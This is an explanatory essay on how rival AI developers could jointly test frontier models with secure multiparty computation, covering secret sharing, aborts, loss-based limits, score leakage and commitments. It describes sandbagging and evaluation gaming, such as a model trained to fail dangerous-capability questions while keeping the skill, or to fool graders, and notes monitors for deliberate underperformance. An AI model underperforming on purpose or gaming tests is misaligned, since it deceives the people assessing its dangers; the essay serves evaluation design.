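# Joint capability testing of a frontier AI model by rival developers using secure multiparty computation: what it costs that any party can stop the run

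## Why rival developers would test a model together, and how a computation can keep their secrets

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs while learning nothing beyond that result. Andrew Yao introduced the two-party case in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. By 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson had proved that parties can compute any function this way, but the method remained too slow for practical use for about twenty years. The first large application was an auction in the Danish sugar beet trade in January 2008.

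Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, could use the same method to test one another's models. A developer normally tests its own model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or at helping someone make a biological weapon, and reports the score. Competitors have the expertise to check that score and little reason to be lenient, but a developer would be especially reluctant to show them its model. With MPC, the competitors could run the test together and see only the score. The method cannot in general prevent one of them from ending the run early, possibly after seeing the score, and leaving the others without it.

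### What the developers would compute, and what they would hide

Suppose developer A has a new model, and rivals B and C each have a hidden test made up of questions, answers or text that A has not seen. In a pooled test, the model answers both sets and all three firms learn the score. Pooling helps because each firm's testers think of different things, and because A cannot have prepared. A developer that has seen a test can train on it, on purpose or by accident, which raises the score on most benchmarks. On a test of dangerous capabilities, however, A might be tempted to lower the score, and could do so by training the model to fail exactly those questions while keeping the underlying skill.

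B may instead want to check a score that A has already published. A then supplies the model and perhaps the test too, because a good set of questions on a subject like virus engineering should also be kept secret. B may have no secret to contribute and want only to learn whether the score is right. B still has to take part in the computation, because it can't rely on a score that A computes alone.

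Placing several models on a common scale is more demanding. Every firm enters a model, all the models take the same tests, and the output is a list of scores or a ranking. Any agreement that requires precautions from a given level of capability needs something like this, or each firm will measure its own model by its own standard. One candidate for the common measure is a model's average error in predicting a fixed body of text, the quantity plotted in the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

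In all of these cases, a developer guards its model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The owner of a hidden test guards the questions, which lose most of their value once the developer under test has read them. The model's answers are a less obvious secret. A competitor can use them to train a cheaper model that approximates the original, a practice known as distillation. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was accusing Chinese laboratories in July 2026 of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against its Claude models, while critics replied that distillation is a standard part of AI development.

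Developers disagree about where testing a rival's model ends and learning from it begins. On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool in their work on GPT-5 (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI defended the use as testing rather than training. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid reverse engineering and using its models to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

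Companies can already let outsiders use a model without giving them its weights by offering an API, an interface through which an outside program sends questions and receives answers. In a joint test, an API protects only some of the secrets, because the tester sees every answer and the developer can see every question sent to its servers.

### What rivals have tried so far

On 27 August 2025, later in the same month as the quarrel over access, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's released models. The two assessments ran simultaneously, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 over a public API, and both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested for sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and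 agree), self-preservation and support for human misuse, among other things, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

In the exchange, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time on OpenAI's tests for false statements, whereas OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and gave more wrong answers. Claude did somewhat worse than those two at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. These results show how models tend to behave, which is what OpenAI said it aimed to explore. It expressly did not attempt full threat modelling, so the exchange is a better precedent for granting access than for measuring dangerous capabilities.

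It also did not put the models on a common scale. OpenAI said it was not making an exact comparison, citing differences in access and its greater familiarity with its own models. In one set of tests, for example, OpenAI reused hostile prompts that human testers had found by working with particular models, and the other models may have different weak points. OpenAI dropped some other tests because the two companies structure their instructions to models differently.

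Releasing only a score from the computation makes grading mistakes harder to catch. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude came out level with o3 once OpenAI had allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Finding such mistakes requires someone to read the model's answers. Developers who hide the answers from each other give up that check or have to build a substitute for it into the computation.

In September 2026 The Information reported, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, that the two companies had come close to a more formal arrangement. According to a Chinese summary of its reporting, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year to run a series of tests on each other's models for vulnerabilities and dangers. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial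 models, but not to unreleased ones. Both undertook not to keep the other's data from the tests.

The companies did not go through with it, and the reason is not public. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, relays a report on The AI Daily Brief that the talks reached the contract stage and the deal was then "abandoned for unknown reasons". This account is third-hand, and everything beyond it is conjecture. Ehsan's own conjectures are that a rival would learn a model's abilities and weak points, that a tester with access could distil the model, and that a written warning from a competitor would expose a developer to lawsuits if it released the model anyway.

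Of these guesses, distillation seems a weak explanation for the end of this deal, because the draft covered only models that any paying customer could already query. The worry that rivals would map the model's weak points is more plausible, since testers would be looking for failures systematically. The worry about liability applies whatever form the access takes, and cryptography does the least to address it. MPC can hide weights, questions and answers, but a bad score that several firms have computed together is still a documented warning.

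Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, has argued that rivals should test models before release. In July 2026 he suggested giving competitors a week or two of early access, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that they do not share unreleased models with one another.

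Musk gave a fuller version on 15 September at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. Every AI company has a test harness, a set of tests for such things as help with biological or nuclear weapons and deliberate deception, and Musk wants each company's model to go through the others' harnesses. 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来"挑刺* (2026) reports that, under the plan, developers would open an API to their peers before release, and a competitor whose objections went unanswered could publicly declare the release unsafe. Musk expects the resulting legal exposure to make developers comply. He wants to include Chinese companies too, although Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, judged a sweeping agreement unlikely at the two governments' summit that month.

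Musk argues for outside testers because models become overfitted to familiar benchmarks and developers, like authors proofreading their own work, stop seeing their mistakes. To address the fear of distillation, he proposes an audit log, in which a tester who tried to copy the model would leave a trail. 李, in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, reports both points, along with a suggestion that companies should publish their testing tools. The log would probably deter crude copying, but it works only after the fact. A log detailed enough to tell testing from distillation would also protect the model's owner by exposing the test owner's questions. Publishing the tools would bring overfitting back if the questions were published too.

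The stakes are higher for everyone before a model is released, because outsiders have not yet seen any of its answers. The 2025 exchange and the 2026 draft avoided that problem by excluding unreleased models. MPC is a way to include them without relying on a promise to delete data afterwards.

### Computing with split secrets

Suppose the developers had a friend they all trusted. Each would give the friend its secret inputs, and the friend would run the test, announce the score and forget the rest. Cryptographers judge real protocols against this imaginary friend. A protocol keeps the inputs private if the parties, exchanging messages only among themselves, learn no more than they would have learned from the friend's announcement.

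The basic tool is secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. Say that firms A, B and C have secret scores of 62, 35 and 83 out of 100 and want to learn only the average. They keep just the last three digits of every sum (arithmetic modulo 1,000), so 2,062 counts as 62. A picks two random numbers, 417 and 880, and calculates the third, 765, that brings the sum to 62. A keeps 417, sends 880 to B and sends 765 to C. B and C split and distribute their own scores the same way.

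| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum, last three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 417 | 880 | 765 | 62 |
| B's score | 903 | 254 | 878 | 35 |
| C's score | 128 | 671 | 284 | 83 |
| Total of the column | 448 | 805 | 927 | 180 |

Each firm now adds up the pieces it holds and announces the total. The totals, 448, 805 and 927, add up to 2,180, which counts as 180. A third of that is 60, the correct average, and no firm has shown its score to another.

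B learns nothing about A's score from the piece A sent it. That piece, 880, was equally likely whether A's score was 62, 5 or 99, because A's other pieces could always make up the difference. Even if B and C combine their pieces, 880 and 765, they learn nothing about A's score until A announces a total.

Publishing the average reveals something about the individual scores. B can subtract its own 35 from the total of 180 and learn that A and C have 145 between them. If B and C share their scores, they can also subtract C's 83 and learn that A scored 62. They could have done the same sum if the trusted friend had announced the average, so this isn't a flaw in the protocol. The protocol keeps each score private except for what the result implies, so privacy depends heavily on which result the parties agree to compute.

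A language model needs multiplication as well as addition. Each firm could add its own pieces without communicating with the other, but the product of two split numbers contains terms in which A holds one factor and B the other. Neither may reveal its factor, so the firms have to exchange further disguised messages to multiply. A large model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces, which is why the method takes so much computing and communication. The rest of the procedure is in principle the same. The firms split the weights and the hidden questions into pieces, compute and grade the model's answers in pieces, and reassemble only the final score.

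### Who has to be honest

The example assumed that nobody misbehaved. Cryptographers model misbehaviour as an adversary who controls some of the participants, called corrupted parties. A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but studies every message for what it can learn. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false numbers, pooling its knowledge with other corrupted parties, or ceasing to respond. The adversary could be a firm's management, an intruder in its network, or one employee with the right access.

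The averaging protocol works if C is semi-honest but fails if C is malicious. C could announce 937 instead of 927, and the three firms would accept an average of 63.3 without noticing. C could also have entered a false score at the start, which no check on the later messages would reveal. Protection against semi-honest parties alone is probably too little for rivals with a product launch at stake.

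Stronger protocols attach a check value to each piece, so that a false announcement is almost certain to fail the check. When C's 937 fails, A and B know it is wrong but cannot find out that the true number was 927, so they can only stop. They are also stuck if C waits until they have announced 448 and 805, adds its own 927 in private, reads off the total of 180 and then disconnects. C then knows the average, while A and B have only 253, which fits every possible total equally well.

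A different way of splitting the numbers would have saved them. Let A hide its score as the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and give each of the three firms one point on the line. A single point is compatible with any score, while any two points fix the line and so the score. If all three firms share their numbers like this they can still add them locally, and when C disappears, A and B have enough points between them to finish. (False points take more work than missing ones. Three points that do not lie on a line show that somebody lied without showing who, and the protocols for that case need further checks.)

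The drawback is that any two firms can now combine their points at any time and read the third firm's secret, before any result is out. Some drawback of this kind is unavoidable with split secrets. Let *n* be the number of parties and *t* the number that may be corrupted. To keep a secret from the corrupted parties, *t* pieces must be too few to rebuild it. For the run to finish after the corrupted parties have left, the remaining *n* − *t* pieces must be enough. Both conditions can hold only if *n* − *t* is greater than *t*, which means that fewer than half of the parties are corrupted. Cryptographers call this assumption an honest majority.

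Two developers can never rely on an honest majority when one of them cheats, because a majority of two is both of them. If the secret is split into pieces, one developer alone would have to be unable to read it but able to finish the computation without the other, which is a contradiction. This limit applies to what may well be the most common case, in which one company checks another's reported score.

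Three developers have an honest majority as long as at most one of them is corrupted. Whether that assumption is safe depends on who the developers are. In a pooled test, B and C both compete with A and would both profit from A's weights, and under the straight-line scheme they could get them just by secretly agreeing to work together. A would have to trust its rivals never to do this with its most valuable asset, and would have no sure way of finding out if they did. Ehsan puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27% and mentions a $3.2 billion gain that Microsoft booked on its investment in Anthropic, so an outsider could reasonably doubt that those three companies would count as three independent parties. The assumption also fails if one intruder gets inside two of the firms, even if all three managements are honest.

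A developer that takes these risks seriously will want its weights to stay secret even if every other participant cheats. Protocols exist that guarantee this and also keep honest parties from accepting a wrong score. However, they cannot in general prevent a participant from stopping the run. The developer under test may have a strong motive to stop it, since by Musk's own account a bad result carries enormous liability. The question is how much a joint test is worth to the other participants when any party can end it, and how they can protect themselves.

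## Deciding what goes into the computation and what comes out

Before the developers choose a protocol, they have to agree on what to measure and how much of the result to release, because nobody can go back over a secret run to look at something else. The amount released also affects the damage from an abort, since a party that leaves with a single yes or no learns less than one that leaves with a detailed score.

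Suppose A, B and C are considering three workloads for a pooled test of A's model. The smallest is 1 million tokens of text for the model to predict. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, typically a short word or part of a longer one.) The second is 1,000 questions with 2,000 generated tokens each, or 2 million tokens in total. The third is 100 agent tasks of 5 million tokens each, or 500 million in total. Computing time grows faster than the token count, because a model can process existing text in large blocks but has to generate new text one token at a time.

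### Four measurements

To measure prediction loss, the firms have A's model read a hidden text and, at every position, assign a probability to each token that might come next. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and average these values over the whole text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A token given 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, and one given 1% adds 4.61, so a lower loss is better. The firms have to hide the weights, the text and the probabilities, and look up the right token's probability without revealing which token it is. However, the model doesn't generate any text, so nobody has to grade its output.

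B's text has to pass through A's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, before A's model can read it. If A shares the tokenizer, B can tokenize the text on its own machines. Otherwise the firms have to run the tokenizer inside the protocol, which is awkward because a tokenizer mostly searches and compares, while secret sharing is best suited to arithmetic.

For a question set with an answer key, A's model writes its 2,000 tokens and the firms compare the final answer with B's key, which is easy if the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter. The generated tokens must stay split into pieces, and the length of each answer must stay secret. If one answer took 300 tokens and another 1,900, an observer could guess which question was harder for the model, so the firms pad every answer to the full 2,000. Models also usually pick each token partly at random. The firms should either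 turn this off or generate the random numbers jointly, because otherwise A could spoil the answers by supplying numbers that always select unlikely words.

To test whether a model can plan a virus-engineering project, B would want free-form answers, which a judge would have to read because an answer key would be little use. In a joint run, the judge is a second model, which receives A's answers and B's marking scheme in pieces split between the firms. A judge with public weights needs less communication than one with secret weights, because each firm can multiply its own piece by a public number without sending any messages, though other steps of the calculation still require them.

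The main weakness is grading mistakes, which already affected the 2025 exchange. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the default grader for the MultiChallenge benchmark frequently mis-scored answers, and a reasoning model did significantly better on the samples OpenAI inspected. Nobody can inspect samples in a secret run, so B could test the grader beforehand on answers from released models. The firms could also run two graders and release how often they disagreed. I expect both precautions to help with honest mistakes.

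 Neither would catch a model that A had trained to write answers the grader misjudges.

In an agent task, the model works towards a goal over many steps. It issues a command, a computer executes it, and the model reads the output before deciding what to do next. Evaluators need long agent tasks because the best models now complete most of the short ones. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had relied on tasks that mostly took people 8 hours or less, and by early 2026 models had nearly saturated even an expanded set (*Progress Report*, 2026). In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

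Agent tasks are hard to run inside a secret computation because an ordinary computer can't execute a command split into meaningless pieces. The firms have to reassemble each command before it reaches the machine, and whoever runs the machine can then read it. If B hosts a simulated company network for A's model to attack, B gets a full record of how the model performs a very sensitive skill, which is good material for distillation. If A hosts the network, A sees B's test. If the task uses the open internet, third parties also see the commands.

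The firms could in principle simulate the whole computer inside the protocol, so that each processor instruction works on split data. That is conceivable for a small puzzle but infeasible for a network of machines running for hours. A more realistic compromise is to hide the model's reasoning between commands and let B see the commands. B could then run automated monitors on them, like those METR uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance in its evaluations.

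### Two loss curves on different scales

Prediction loss is the easiest of these measurements to run in secret, and in November 2026 it became a subject of discussion between rivals. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published the company's own figures and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and log-perplexity is the loss itself.)

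The curve covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them on a fixed set of data from its own codebase that it had held out of training, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99, and at 47% its loss would be 0.76. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

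*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. In the same passage, Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

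Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Readers can't tell from the two curves which company is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

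Part of the difference in units comes from the tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss per token, so comparing the raw losses would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI's own curve may have the same problem, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) passes on a concern that the curve may not correct for the change.

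### Bits per byte and a joint run

The remedy is to divide the total loss by the size of the text instead of by the number of tokens. Let *L* be the average loss per token, *T* the number of tokens and *B* the number of bytes in the text (a byte holds one ordinary English letter). Then

bits per byte = (*L* × *T*) / (*B* × ln 2)

where dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms into bits. Suppose that A's tokenizer cuts a text of 4 million bytes into 1 million tokens and A's model has a loss of 0.80 per token. B's tokenizer cuts the same text into 1.25 million tokens and B's model has a loss of 0.64. The total is 800,000 in both cases, and both models score 0.289 bits per byte. They predict the text equally well, yet a limit of 0.70 per token would have stopped B and let A continue.

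Correcting the units doesn't help if the firms use different texts. In a joint run on B's and C's hidden text, the protocol would add up the logarithms, divide by the public number of bytes and release the result. OpenAI could then use its own codebase to test Claude without showing Anthropic the code. If the text were new and public instead of hidden, each developer could run the test itself, but its rivals would have to trust the number it reported.

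To rank all three models, the firms would also have to account for each model's advantage on its own firm's text. A model that has trained on other parts of B's codebase will predict B's code more easily. One fair way is to compare each pair of models on the remaining firm's text: A and B on C's, A and C on B's, and B and C on A's. A varied mixture of text is probably safer than a single source. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested publicly downloadable models on mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for tokenizers. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, but losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as well.

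A million tokens is probably enough. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of about 2, the average over a million independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.002. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the true error is larger. Even an error of 0.01, five times as large, would be smaller than the 0.013 by which OpenAI's loss has been falling each month.

### Anthropic's objections to loss

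Kaplan values loss as a research tool but doubts that a limit can be based on it alone. Loss measures the raw model after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. It does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises solving problems and receives rewards. A would therefore have to enter the raw model into the joint run rather than the one it intends to release.

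oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures, with capability measured by Anthropic's own index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

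Ivanov's results suggest how much loss misses. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year on a similar index, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models were improving. Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading companies' secret models. (Indices of this kind merge many benchmarks into one number, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a statistical method for doing so even when the models took different tests.)

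Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay within a limit with almost no effort, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can be arbitrarily capable. Hiding the text would not prevent this, because the trick works on any text that contains a Z, but the firms could cap the loss from any single token. A subtler trick is to flatten all the model's probabilities slightly, which raises the loss but leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. The protocol could undo that by trying several degrees of sharpening and keeping the lowest loss, but A might well find another trick that its rivals had not thought of.

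The remaining objection is that developers under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that developers could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

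A joint run does nothing about these incentives. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki concedes in his own post: loss is hard to compare across companies, it is far removed from evaluations that anyone can act on, it misses progress outside pretraining, and the floor below which it cannot fall is unknown. MPC could solve only the first. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those measurements need questions or agent tasks, so the joint run that needs the least computation would probably have to be accompanied by one that needs more.

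### How much a score gives away

The firms can put an upper limit, in bits, on what an output like the average in the earlier example gives away. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question, and an output with *N* possible values can convey at most log₂ *N* bits. For the test of 1,000 questions the firms could release any of the following:

| Output | Possible values | Maximum information |
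|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong for each question | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |
| Number of correct answers | 1,001 | 10 bits |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5% | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| Above or below a threshold | 2 | 1 bit |

None of these outputs is large enough to leak the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits, and no realistic series of scores comes close to that. But even a few numbers can be commercially revealing. Mowshowitz inferred from OpenAI's loss curve that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from work after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pachocki accepted that publishing the curve would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Checking whether models are within a common limit requires only one bit of output per model, and a joint run could produce that bit without revealing the curve.

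A single bit is a crude measurement, though. A model whose true success rate is exactly at a 60% threshold will score below it about half the time, and B and C cannot tell a near miss from a weak model. Rounding the score to a few broad bands may be a sensible compromise.

The maximum also applies to each run separately, and the parties can choose their inputs with the output in mind. Suppose B supplies all 1,000 questions and the model always answers a given question the same way. In one run the model gets 734 right. B then replaces one question with another whose key lists an answer the model cannot give, and the score drops to 733. B now knows that the model answered the replaced question correctly. This would also work if C had supplied half the test, because C's unchanged questions would add the same amount to both scores.

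B can learn more from each run by repeating questions. It enters one question once, a second twice, a third four times, and keeps doubling until it enters a ninth 256 times. These copies take up 511 entries, and B fills the rest of the test with impossible questions. Every combination of right and wrong answers produces a different total, so one score reveals all nine results. At nine questions per run, B could get the results for 1,000 questions in 112 runs. The firms could have the protocol reject exact copies, but B could paraphrase the questions.

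Releasing only "above" or "below" slows B down without stopping it. Suppose the threshold is 600 correct answers. B can use binary search to find how many of its questions it must replace with impossible ones before the output flips. This takes about ten runs and leaves the model with exactly 599 correct answers. B can then replace one of the impossible questions with any question it likes, and the output changes to "above" only if the model gets that question right, so each further run reveals whether the model can answer one chosen question.

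A can learn about the tests in a similar way. It could enter a model that answers only genetics questions correctly, and the score would show roughly how many of B's questions are about genetics.

The simplest protection is to limit the number of runs and keep the test the same across them. An aborted run should count towards the limit, because the party that stopped it may already have seen the output. The firms can also add random noise to the score, as long as they generate it jointly so that nobody can subtract it. For differential privacy, they might draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10 questions. Replacing one question changes the true score by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any released score by at most a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1. This noise has a standard deviation of 14 questions, about the same as the chance error already present in a 1,000-question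 test when the model gets 70% right.

The protection weakens with each run. After ten runs the factor can reach e, about 2.7, so the number of runs still needs a limit even with noise. Noise also protects single questions much better than it protects a topic that fills half the test.

### Who receives the result

The protocol can deliver different outputs to different participants. If all three firms receive the score, B and C get the evidence they wanted, and A gives its competitors the most information. This arrangement also lets a corrupted party see the score and withhold it from the others.

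If only A receives the score, a rival learns nothing by stopping the run, and A can fix the model before release without anyone else finding out about the problem. But A can also hide a bad result. The protocol could digitally sign the score, so that A could later prove the true score to a customer or regulator but could not pass off a better one. B and C would still have to rely on A to disclose the score.

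The firms could instead send the score to an outsider, such as a regulator or a public testing institute, which may also help against withholding. Rivals would then learn nothing about A's position, and A could not suppress the result by itself. The outsider could receive more detail than A would give a competitor, such as separate scores on B's and C's tests. The firms could also combine these arrangements, giving A the full score, the outsider the detailed scores, and B and C one bit. Because recipients can talk to each other, A should agree to the outputs only if it could accept one recipient having all of them.

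## Making sure the right model and fair tests are used

Even after the firms agree on what to measure, they can enter the wrong model or unfair questions, and a secure protocol will compute correctly on whatever they enter. If A enters last year's model instead of its new one, the protocol accurately measures the old model, and B and C see a reassuringly low score. B has a reason to cheat too, because a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities counts against A. B could enter questions that almost any model can answer, or an answer key that accepts wrong answers, to make A's model look too dangerous to release.

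Even the strongest protocol lets a party substitute a false input. Goldreich (1998), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, explains that a party could do this even if everyone gave their inputs to a trusted third party, so a protocol that imitates the third party can't prevent it either. The protocol only ensures that a cheating party must choose its false input without knowing the others' inputs. Goldreich notes in a footnote that if the other parties can verify an input, a protocol can force its owner either to join with the correct input or to stay out. The firms therefore need something to verify the inputs against.

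### Committing to the model and the tests

A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret input without revealing it. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a locked box that the owner hands over while keeping the key. The recipient can't look inside, and the owner can no longer change the contents.

A can make a commitment with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody knows how to find two files that produce the same string. A adds a long random number to the file of weights and publishes the hash of the combined file. The random number matters most for small inputs. If B published the plain hash of an answer key to ten multiple-choice questions with four options each, A could hash all 1,048,576 possible keys and see which one matched.

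The joint run would then go as follows:

1. A publishes a commitment to its weights, and B and C publish commitments to their tests, before anyone has seen a result.
2. Each firm splits its input and its random number into pieces and distributes them.
3. The protocol recomputes the hashes from the pieces and compares them with the published ones.
4. If they all match, the protocol scores the model. If one does not, the protocol stops and reveals only which input failed.

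The commitments remain in force for later runs, so A cannot use an abort as an opportunity to swap models.

Step 3 takes a lot of computation for a large model. A trillion weights of 8 bits each fill 15.6 billion blocks of 512 bits. The common hash function SHA-256 takes roughly 22,500 single-bit multiplications per block, or about 350 trillion for the whole model. A protocol that managed a billion of these a second would need four days to check the weights. Hash functions designed for secret-shared arithmetic would be faster, and the firms could keep the checked pieces for later runs.

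*From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) describes a variant in which the parties commit publicly to each piece of their inputs. A party that later alters a piece it received from someone else fails to open the commitment, so the others know who cheated.

The score also depends on more than the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on proofs that a model ran correctly, lists other things that a commitment has to cover, including the tokenizer version and the rule for choosing each token. If A entered its real weights with the wrong tokenizer, the model would receive garbled text and fail. A should therefore commit to these settings too, along with any standing instructions it gives the model.

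### Matching the committed model to the one in use

A could still commit to a model that it never uses for anything else. If A's model is already on the market, B and C can query it and check whether the answers could have come from the committed weights. Researchers have studied the closely related problem of how a customer who pays for a named model can check that the provider is serving it.

Some providers apparently do not serve the model they claim to. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints (addresses at which a program can reach a model) run by three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares the answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Most such resellers are anonymous individuals, so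 this is weak evidence about how a large developer would behave.

A careful model substitution is hard to detect from the text of the answers alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed versions, and the classifiers did no better than chance. They also describe how a provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Comparing the probabilities that an API reports for each token worked better, but the auditor needs a copy of the claimed model to do this.

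An auditor who has a copy of the claimed model can also learn more from the text of an endpoint's answers. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) send 200 prompts to the endpoint and use the copy to calculate how improbable each answer is, compared with what that model would typically write. Honest providers use different settings, so the method first finds the temperature (the degree of randomness) that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still far too improbable. On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a provider secretly took 10% of its answers from another model, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings.

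The method was worst at detecting the previous release of the same model. With one provider's copy of that release and answers of ordinary length, it detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model. A copy of A's model trained only to fail at virology would probably be even closer to the original. If every answer came from the wrong model, a case Mei and colleagues did not test, fitting the temperature to the batch could also hide part of the difference.

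A more sensitive method requires the provider's cooperation. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the auditor use the same random numbers, so the auditor's copy of the model should choose nearly the same tokens. Rounding differences between computers prevent exact agreement, but over 98% of tokens matched. From 300 tokens, the researchers could distinguish a model almost perfectly from a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Smaller changes were sometimes hard to tell from the effects of different hardware and software.

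B and C can't use either method themselves, because A won't give them its weights, but the joint run already holds the weights in pieces and could do the auditor's work. B would send everyday prompts to A's public model through an ordinary customer account and enter the answers into the run as a hidden text. The protocol would calculate their probability under the committed weights and release one bit, match or no match. Two hundred answers of up to 400 tokens would add at most 80,000 tokens plus the prompts, compared with a million in the smallest workload considered earlier. Searching for the best temperature would add more computation, since *API-TAIL* tries 151 of them. Secret sharing works on whole numbers, so the protocol would run a slightly different version of the model from the one on A's servers, and the firms would have to calibrate the threshold carefully to allow for this. A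 standing instruction can also trigger a false alarm. One endpoint that added its own instruction failed 79% of the audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones.

After a match, B and C would want to know whether A later changes the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check without access to the weights. The auditor finds prompts at which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so the auditor only has to repeat a few of these prompts and see whether the model still alternates between the two tokens. Over 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes, one of which the provider's public change log confirmed. In laboratory tests, the method rated a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged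 one about 90% of the time, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. It cannot tell a harmless update from an important one. A would have to make a new commitment after each update, and the firms would have to decide which updates call for a new test.

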